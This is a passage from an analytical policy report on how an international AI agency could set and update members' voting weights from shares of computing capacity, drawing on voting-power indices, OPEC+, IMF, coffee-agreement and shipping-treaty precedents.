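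This is good evidence against a limit much slower than the quantity it follows, but weaker evidence against a limit of two or three points a year, which would let members catch up between periods of rapid change. A treaty could also require an automatic correction whenever the remaining gap grew too large, like the misalignment limit proposed for the World Bank.

The UN has considered yearly recalculation of dues since 1997 without adopting it. Supporters say it would use fresher data and replace a large change every three years with smaller yearly ones. Opponents say it would make dues less predictable, complicate national budgets and require the General Assembly's approval every year. An AI agency could avoid most of these problems by setting dues separately from votes and letting new voting weights take effect automatically.

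### When a small change in weight moves a lot of power

Even a one-point change can matter a great deal if it carries a member across a threshold. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is a common way to measure voting power. It considers every possible group of members that could vote in favour. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without it. If *η*ᵢ is the number of winning groups to which member *i* is critical, its power is

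*β*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ/(*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *η*ₙ).

Take three members, A, B and C, in a body where a decision needs 51 of 100 votes.

| Votes of A, B and C | Winning groups | Times each is critical | Power of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | AB, AC, ABC | 3, 1, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 49, 31, 20 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 2, 2, 2 | 33.3% each |

When A loses one vote to B, A's power falls by almost half. C's power rises by two-thirds, although its votes have not changed, because B and C together now have 51 votes and can win without A.

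Power changes only when an update turns a losing group into a winning one, or the reverse. The votes could shift from 49, 31 and 20 to 34, 33 and 33 without affecting anyone's power, since any two members would still win. *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation* (2012) maps the power of three members for different weights and shows that the largest becomes a dictator as soon as it can meet the threshold alone.

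A member can also have votes but no power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) notes that this happened to Luxembourg in the Council that made laws for the six founding members of what became the EU. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote, the others had two or four each, and a decision needed twelve. The others' votes could never total eleven, so Luxembourg's vote could never make the difference. *Voting in the European Union* reports that after Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg had as much power as Denmark and Ireland, with one vote fewer than either.

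Weight and power can even move in opposite directions. Petróczy cites a study of a proposed IMF reform in which 38 countries would have lost weight but gained power. Earlier work had proved that this can happen in any weighted system with at least seven voters. An incumbent might therefore resist an update that would not reduce its power, or accept one that would reduce it greatly.

On the ten-year path, yearly recalculation cuts the leader's share of the votes by 19 points over nine years, to 51% in year 10. If decisions need more than half the votes, the leader keeps 100% of the power throughout those nine years. In year 11 its share of the votes falls to 50%, and its power falls to 70%. Losing one more point to the challenger would reduce its power to 50%.

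### Problems with the index

These results depend heavily on treating the other countries as a single bloc. If they were twelve countries voting separately with 1% each, the leader's power would be 100% with 51% of the votes, 99.9% with 50% and 99.0% with 49%. Either way, the leader can no longer act alone once it drops to 50%. But with fourteen potential partners it can find one easily, whereas with three it may have to make real concessions.

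The Banzhaf index also assumes, in effect, that every member votes yes or no at random. The votes of many small members then tend to cancel out, which makes a single large member look very powerful. Petróczy gives the example of a member with 20% of the votes when 100 equal members share the rest and decisions need half. The large member's power is 74% by the Banzhaf index but 25% by the Shapley–Shubik index, which counts how often a member tips the result when members join a group in random order. Small states often coordinate, so neither figure would be a good basis for a treaty. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF because other research found that Shapley–Shubik tends to understate the largest member's influence.

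The Banzhaf index is especially misleading about vetoes. Petróczy finds that at an 85% threshold, the United States, Japan, China and Germany each score 2.90% on the index at the IMF, even though only the United States can block a decision alone. The index counts how often a member is critical to a winning group, and at such a high threshold nearly every winning group needs all four. Negotiators should check who can pass or block a decision alone before they look at any index.

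### Double majorities, thresholds and notice

A double majority requires enough weighted votes and enough member states. In the three-member example, also requiring two of the three members changes nothing, because every winning group already has at least two. A double majority does help in the four-member agency. The table shows the leader's power when decisions need more than half the votes, and when they also need three of the four members.

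| Leader's votes | Votes only | Votes and three of four members |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 70% | 40% |
| 49% | 50% | 25% |

The double majority removes the sudden loss at 50% and reduces the one at 49% by taking away most of the leader's power from the beginning. The leader may therefore refuse to sign. A double majority may suit an inspectorate that needs cooperation from many governments better than a laboratory that depends on the leader's money.

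It does not prevent every surprise either. When the United Kingdom left the EU, the seven smallest remaining members lost power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, even though their population shares rose, according to *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018).

Another safeguard is to require more than one member to block a decision. The EU's four-country minimum for a blocking minority excludes only 21 of more than 67 million possible blocking groups, according to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023). But in an agency dominated by a few states, a similar minimum could decide the outcome of a vote. If two of the four members in the example had to object, the other three could outvote a leader with half the world's capacity.

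Members could also adjust the threshold instead of the weights. For the IMF, Petróczy finds that members' power comes closest to their voting weight when decisions need 58% or 59% of the votes. The United States, with 16.5% of the votes, has 23.3% of the power at a 50% threshold and 16.9% at 58%. But at 58%, only 26% of all possible groups of members could pass a decision, compared with about half at 50%, so the body would find it harder to act.

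A published formula gives a similar answer for the IMF, about 61%. It adds 1 to the square root of the sum of the squared weights and halves the result. For an agency whose members have 50, 30, 12 and 8% of the votes, the formula gives 80%. If decisions needed at least 80%, the two largest members would share all the power equally. If they needed more than 80%, each would have 37.5% of the power and the other two 12.5% each. So the formula does not suit a body this small, because choosing "at least" or "more than" can determine whether two members have any power. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014) also concludes that changing the threshold matters even when members' weights are nearly equal.

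None of these remedies protects a veto that a member is about to lose. Advance notice would at least let the member's government prepare, and a change limit provides some notice automatically. If a veto requires more than a third of the votes and a member's share can fall by at most two points per update, a member with 40% keeps its veto through at least three updates, even if its share drops to 38, 36 and then 34%.

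Members also get warning under a four-year average, because three of the four annual shares used in the next update are already known. If a member had 38, 35 and 32% of capacity in those years, it would lose its veto only if its next share were below about 28.3%. The secretariat could publish this figure every year. The treaty could also add a fixed delay, so that a member kept its veto for two years after its weight first fell below the veto threshold.

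However, notice is risky because an incumbent then knows how long it has left to use its veto, gather votes to suspend the formula, or leave while it is still strong. Notice is safest where the incumbent cannot stop the update alone and the members can use the time to negotiate guarantees on a few subjects. A delay helps only if capacity is still changing when the delay ends; otherwise the incumbent takes the same loss two years later.

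### A sudden build-out in the Gulf

For a stress test, suppose that the newcomer is a Gulf state and that in year 6 it opens a campus holding 10% of the world's capacity from then on. Every country's existing share shrinks by a tenth, and the Gulf state's total share jumps from 5% to 15.3% in a year. In a separate run, an attack or a power failure disables some of the challenger's chips for year 6 only, removing 10% of the world's capacity and about two-fifths of the challenger's.

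| Updating rule | Build-out: average gap | Build-out: largest change | Temporary loss: average gap | Temporary loss: largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed votes, or a blocked review | 14.8 | 0 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Yearly recalculation | 2.7 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Four-year average of shares | 6.5 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Two-point change limit | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Approved five-year review | 9.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

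Yearly recalculation gives the Gulf state its new votes in one step, in year 7. The four-year average raises its share from 3.7% to 6.9% that year and to 16.3% by year 10. The coffee method, which averages quantities, would have raised it from about 4.5% to about 11% in a single update, so it would offer little protection.

The two-point limit now performs much worse than it did on the steady path. In year 10 the Gulf state has only 11% of the votes with 17% of the capacity, while the leader still has 54% of the votes with 45% of the capacity. The leader loses its majority in year 8 under yearly recalculation and in year 10 under the average, but keeps it throughout under the limit.

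The limit also holds back the challenger, which is due to gain only 1.3 points in year 7, well within the limit. Because every member gets the same fraction of its due change, the Gulf state's jump reduces that gain to 0.2. The treaty could instead apply the limit to each member separately and give the challenger its full gain. The leader would then lose 2 points, the bloc would lose 1.5, and the Gulf state would gain 2. That would leave 0.2 points unassigned, and another rule would be needed to allocate them. The amount is small here, but a similar imbalance would arise at every update in which the limit applied.

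### A sudden loss of capacity

A temporary loss shows the main weakness of yearly recalculation. The challenger's chips fail in year 6, but because the data are a year old, its share of the votes doesn't fall until year 7, when it drops from 22.5% to 16.4%. The chips are running again by then, so the challenger has too few votes for a year because of a problem it has already solved. Its share rises to 27% in year 8.

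With a four-year average, the challenger's votes hardly change in year 7, staying at 19.3%. But the bad year remains in the base period until year 10, when the challenger has 25.3% instead of the 27.4% it would otherwise have had. Under the change limit, the bad year affects votes for longer. The challenger's votes fall in year 7 and the limit then slows their recovery, so in year 10 the challenger has 24.4% instead of 27%.

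A five-year review misses the loss if it happens in year 6, just after the data cut-off. If the chips had failed in year 5, the challenger would have received 13.9% of the votes instead of 22.5%, and kept the lower share for five years. A review therefore needs a base period of several years even more than a yearly update does.

If a loss is permanent, an average keeps giving the country credit for capacity it no longer has. This harms the country when the average is used to set its UN dues. Kazakhstan, whose economy had shrunk sharply after the Soviet Union broke up, complained in 1997 that its share of the budget did not reflect its real capacity to pay. It supported a shorter base period and an end to change limits, according to a UN record of the debate. If the average were used to set votes, the country would welcome the delay and its rivals would complain.

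The agency could distinguish the two cases by using the median of the last three years' shares, rescaled to add up to 100%. After the one-year failure, the challenger's shares would be 20.3, 22.5 and 16.4%, with a median of 20.3%, so its votes would stay at about 20%. A permanent loss would count in full once it had lasted two years. The same method would delay the Gulf state's jump by a year without making it smaller, so the treaty would still need a change limit to spread it out.

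## Disputed data, changed formulas and members who leave

In the worked examples, every member accepts the capacity figures and stays in the agency, and the formula keeps measuring the right thing. Existing organisations have had trouble with all three. OPEC+, an alliance of oil producers, is deadlocked over figures that it hired outside experts to produce.

### OPEC+ and its outside assessors

OPEC+, which consists of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and allies such as Russia, limits oil supply by giving members output targets. Each target depends on the member's baseline, an agreed figure for how much oil it can produce, so a higher baseline generally lets a member sell more. Earlier attempts to assess capacity led to quarrels, and Angola left OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had requested.

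In November 2025 Opec+ ministers agreed that outsiders would measure members' capacity every year, according to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). Capacity means the highest crude oil output a member could reach within 90 days and then sustain for a year, allowing for planned maintenance. An American firm would assess most members, and a non-American firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, which are under sanctions. Iran's baseline for 2027 would simply be its average output from August to October 2026. The assessors were to finish by September 2026, and a new round would begin each March.

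The plan stalled when members had to adopt the results. The American firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day in its preliminary findings (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026). Iraq and Kazakhstan both said their figures were too low. On 29 November 2026 the alliance put off its decision to 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allows (Al-Monitor, *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*, 2026). Talks with the assessors can run until the end of March, by which time the round for 2028 should have begun. Existing targets continue for at least the first quarter of 2027.

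Iraq's oil ministry called its objection "purely technical", according to Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026). But on the same day, Iraq's deputy prime minister for energy said the country was negotiating for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day. Iraq reportedly puts its own capacity at only 5.2 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026). If both reports are right, Iraq wants more than a corrected measurement. Sources told Reuters that Iraqi officials had discussed suspending the country's membership, which the ministry denied. Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026) reported the denial on 2 December.

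Independent assessors could not settle the matter because members kept the right to reject their figures. In June 2026 ministers called the assessment a "reference" for the 2027 baselines, according to Alriyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*. Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (2026) reports that Iraq's oil ministry said the same month that members would handle demands over capacity by consensus. Under consensus, one member's objection can delay everyone's figures. An AI agency would probably face the same problem if it hired good assessors but let its members decide whether to adopt their figures.

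More money is at stake in OPEC+ than in most voting disputes. At $70 a barrel, the right to sell another 300,000 barrels a day is worth about $7.7 billion a year. OPEC+ therefore resembles an agency that rations computing power more closely than one that only inspects data centres.

Oil capacity is also harder to measure than installed chips, because it is a forecast of what wells could produce. Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October 2026, against a quota of almost 10 million. Jorge León, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, said that every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary. Members of an AI agency would make similar arguments about data centres that were damaged or short of electricity, but the agency could avoid most of them by counting only working chips.

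Iran's baseline shows the danger of a crude fallback. Ministers based it on the three months before war broke out in February 2026, so it would fall if the war reduced Iran's output in those months. A fallback for missing AI data should cover a longer period.

### When nobody knew whether a treaty applied

The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 aims to stop ships from spreading harmful species in the water they carry for balance. It was to take effect a year after at least 30 states, with a combined 35% of the world's merchant shipping tonnage, had joined. The convention did not specify a source or date for the tonnage figures.

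By the end of November 2015, 47 states had ratified. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, gets its tonnage figures from a private company, IHS Maritime & Trade. IMO's *Entry into force still unconfirmed* (2015) explains that the company normally supplies one set as at 30 June, for calculating members' dues, and another as at 31 December, for treaty purposes. The June figures came out on 16 December. On those figures, Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana, which had ratified in November, might just have brought the total to 35%. But some of the data were unverified, and some members' fleets had grown or shrunk since June.

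The IMO ordered a full check, and until January 2016 shipowners could not tell whether the ballast water convention would apply from 24 November 2016. On 19 January, Maritime Professional's *BWM Convention Falls Short on Tonnage* (2016) reported that the November 2015 ratifications had not been enough. The verified total was 34.35% of tonnage (ECO Magazine, *IMO*). Finland's accession in September 2016 raised it to 35.14% (Winston & Strawn, *International Ballast Water Convention to Enter into Force on September 8, 2017*, 2016), and the convention took effect a year later.

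An AI treaty could easily have the same problem, because its founders might require ratification by states with a certain share of the world's compute. Suppose the requirement is 60% and the states that have ratified hold 61%. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of the chips in use at the end of any quarter are new. If the ratifying states receive only 55% of those new chips, their share falls to 59.8%, so whether they meet the requirement depends on which quarter's figures are used. The treaty could avoid this by fixing each state's share in advance, as the new coffee agreement does.

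### A cut-off date, a named source and an appeal

An AI treaty should state what date the data refer to, who supplies them, and who takes over if the supplier closes or a government blocks its work. For example, the agency could count chips as of 31 December, publish provisional figures by the end of March, accept corrections until the end of April and apply the new weights on 1 July.

Members also need a way to challenge mistakes, but an appeal should not suspend the new weights. If it did, a member due to lose votes could keep them for months by filing an appeal, however weak its case. The treaty could let the secretariat's figures take effect on schedule while a small panel hears the appeal and rules within 90 days. If the panel upheld the appeal, the secretariat would correct the weights from then on.

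One disputed figure is a poor reason to delay recalculating everyone else's votes. Suppose the secretariat counts 100 units of compute across all members, including 10 for a member that claims 12. That member's share is 10% by the secretariat's count and 11.8% (12/102) by its own. A member with 20 units has either 20% or 19.6%, so the dispute hardly affects it.

However, a member with a good case may lose an important vote while it waits. The treaty could let the panel order a second vote if the corrected weights would have changed the result. The treaty should also limit appeals to errors in the data or arithmetic. A member that dislikes the formula would have to seek to change it.

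The IMO verified the tonnage figures that decided whether the convention entered into force, but it did not alter the June figures used for dues, even though some were unverified. An error in dues lasts only until the next assessment, while an error about entry into force could bind shipowners to rules that were not yet law. An AI agency could likewise accept small errors in ordinary updates and reserve a full check for updates that would give a member a veto or remove one. The check would need its own deadline, after which the provisional figures would apply.

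### Who could count the chips

Governments have the legal power to make companies report their chips, but they have a stake in the result. Research groups such as Epoch AI have less at stake, but they cannot enter data centres and must often estimate. A commercial assessor could get access by contract, as in OPEC+, although China and the United States might each reject a firm from the other country. If the agency used two firms, both should assess some of the same sites so that members could see whether the firms' methods agreed.

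In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a Global Compute Registry that could supply much of the data. The International Compute Governance Consortium, a new body open to all countries, would run the registry with backing from the G7 group of large advanced economies. Anyone with a large computing cluster located or operating in a member state would report its location and capacity. Owners would also report transfers, especially to non-members. They would have to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and report which customers they gave access to and for what kind of use.

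The consortium would publish a yearly report on the amount of compute available worldwide and its likely growth. CFG wants to base safety standards on the data and does not propose using them for votes. But the registry would cover location, owners and users, so it could support any of the three attribution rules. The registry in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be more up to date but would collect less about customers.

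States may overstate their capacity to gain votes or understate it to avoid dues and limits.

**Secret military clusters.** CFG's rule applies to any entity, presumably including armed forces, but few governments would publish the location of a military data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest finding unreported chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. These methods may reveal that a cluster exists without giving an exact count of its chips. Intelligence is also awkward to use as evidence in an appeal, because a government may refuse to show how it obtained the information.

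The simplest rule is to give no votes for undeclared chips. A government could then choose between secrecy and votes, and the agency would not have to prove the size of a hidden cluster to calculate voting weights. It would still have to look for hidden clusters if the treaty limited training. Members might also let a government declare a single national total for its military chips without disclosing their locations. The agency could compare that total with chip sales, though smuggling makes this a weak check for China.

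**Rented capacity.** A company can rent thousands of chips in another country for a few weeks. If the agency credited capacity to its users based on a single date, a short contract in December could affect a country's votes for a year. Averaging use over the whole year would reduce this problem, since a company that rented 60,000 chips for one month would be credited with 5,000. But CFG's registry would not cover a cluster entirely outside the member states, even if a company from a member state rented it.

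If a member refuses inspections, the agency can no longer verify its chips, but removing them all from the formula at once could take away most of a large member's votes over one dispute. The treaty could instead keep using the last verified quantity until inspectors return. Suppose a country with 20% of members' compute refuses inspections, and everyone else's compute then grows 2.5-fold each year. The country's counted share would fall to 9.1% after one year and 3.8% after two. The treaty must freeze the quantity of chips rather than the country's share, because freezing the share would let the country keep its votes.

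This penalty is gradual and takes effect without a vote, but it works only on a state that values its voting power. A government with something important to hide may accept the loss of votes or leave the agency.

### Members who leave

The United States gave notice on 29 March 2018 that it would leave the International Coffee Agreement, according to the International Coffee Organization. The evidence does not support reading this as a large member abandoning a body that recalculated its votes every year.

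The American government gave no public reason when news of its withdrawal came out. Daily Coffee News' *The United States is Withdrawing from the International Coffee Agreement* (2018) linked the decision to the Trump administration's "America First" policy. The other members asked the United States to reconsider, pointing out that the two main American coffee associations wanted it to stay (International Coffee Council, *Invitation to the United States of America to Reconsider Its Decision*, 2018).

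A delegation took this request to Washington on 7 June. American officials replied that the decision was final. An internal review had concluded that the government could support the coffee sector more efficiently outside the organisation, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Resolution 462* (2018). The organisation's account of the meeting does not mention votes or the voting formula. Dues depended on votes, so the formula affected the cost of membership, but there is no sign that American officials objected to the formula itself.

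The coffee case shows that a calculated vote is not enough to keep a member that sees little use in the organisation. The United States had left once before and returned, so different administrations evidently valued membership differently. The country lost little by leaving because the organisation no longer controlled exports. A country leaving an AI agency could lose much more if members shared chips or models, but perhaps not if the agency only inspected.

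The United Arab Emirates' departure from OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026 is closer to the problem of a rising member. The UAE had expanded its capacity and saw itself as one of the most constrained members, according to Argus' *UAE calls time on Opec to chart its own path*. It left even though OPEC+ had raised the country's baseline several times and the new assessors were due to report within months. DW reports that the UAE's official statement cited its national interest and a review of its production policy and capacity, while Hürriyet Daily News attributes the exit to anger over Saudi-led quotas.

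The UAE left OPEC to escape a limit on its sales, so its exit is only weak evidence about votes. But it suggests that an update can come too late, and that a promise of better figures may not keep a country that expects to do well alone. Other states can also encourage a member to leave. According to Ya Libnan, Reuters reported that American officials had urged Iraq to consider leaving OPEC. A government that wanted to weaken an AI agency could similarly urge a Gulf state that relied on that government's chips to consider leaving.

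A formula also needs a rule for when a very large member leaves. Suppose four members have 50, 30, 12 and 8% of the votes, and the largest withdraws. Dividing its votes among the others in proportion to their shares gives them 60, 24 and 16%, so the member that had 30% can now pass any simple-majority decision alone. The two small members might then leave as well. The treaty could prevent this by capping each member's share below 50%, or by requiring at least two members to support every decision.

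A longer notice period would help members prepare for a withdrawal. When Turkey left the coffee agreement in 2017, its withdrawal took effect after only 90 days. An AI agency could require a year's notice. During that year, inspections would continue, and the departing state would keep its votes on ordinary business but not on changes to the treaty.

### When the formula measures the wrong thing

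A formula can give poor results even when the data are accurate. One based on the peak speed of chips may become misleading if memory comes to matter more, or if better algorithms let a country do much more with the same hardware. Members then need a way to change the formula without reopening every argument about votes.

| Procedure | Where bargaining can return | What applies if members do not agree |
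|---|---|---|
| Treaty amendment | Over the text, then during ratification | The old formula, with new data every year |
| Scheduled technical review that members must approve | Over the proposal, once members know who gains | The old formula, with new data every year |
| Scheduled technical review that members can only reject | Over who conducts the review and how many votes can reject it | The reviewers' proposal |
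| Expert body with limited powers | Over appointments and the limits | The experts' decision, within those limits |

A treaty amendment is the best way to change political choices, such as the number of basic votes or which state gets credit for a data centre. It gives every government a clear chance to consent, but it is slow, as the long wait for the new coffee formula shows. A delay that long could span several generations of AI chips.

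A scheduled review, say every four years, at least forces members to examine the formula. But if they must approve the result, each will calculate its own votes before deciding whether the method is sound. OPEC+ shows how a technical exercise can then turn into a negotiation. Obstruction would be harder if the reviewers' proposal took effect unless members with two-thirds of the votes rejected it. However, an incumbent with more than a third of the votes could then protect a proposal that favoured it, so the choice of reviewers would matter a great deal.

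An expert body can act faster, but members will accept it only if they know how much of the formula it can change. It could be allowed to adjust the factors for comparing chips and the minimum cluster size, but not basic votes or attribution. CFG likewise wants its consortium to adjust technical thresholds regularly, but does not discuss using this method for votes.

The limit should apply to members' calculated shares as well as to the technical factors, because a small adjustment to a factor can move many votes. Suppose a country has 80% of members' compute measured by speed and 60% measured by memory bandwidth. If the experts gave the two measures equal weight at once, its share would fall from 80% to 70%. If each revision could move a member's share by at most two points, the experts could give bandwidth a weight of only 10% in the first year, which would lower the country's share to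 78%. With yearly revisions and no other changes, they would need five years to reach equal weights.

Governments would still compete to appoint sympathetic experts to such a body, and companies would lobby for measures that favoured their chips. Fixed, non-renewable terms would help, as would requiring the experts to publish their reasons and supporting tests before the secretariat calculates each country's votes. Outsiders could still work out roughly who would gain, but the experts would have to defend the change as a better measurement.

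It would probably work best to let experts set the technical factors and leave the political choices to treaty amendments. While members negotiate an amendment, the agency should keep applying the existing formula to new data. If it kept the old voting weights instead, an incumbent could stop all recalculation by disputing the formula.

This default does harm if chip counts are no longer a good measure of AI capacity. The treaty could therefore let the expert body declare the formula unfit by a large majority. Members would then have two years to agree on a replacement. If they failed, a replacement drafted by the experts would take effect, subject to the usual change limit. Members should adopt this clause at the founding, while they are still unsure who would benefit from it.
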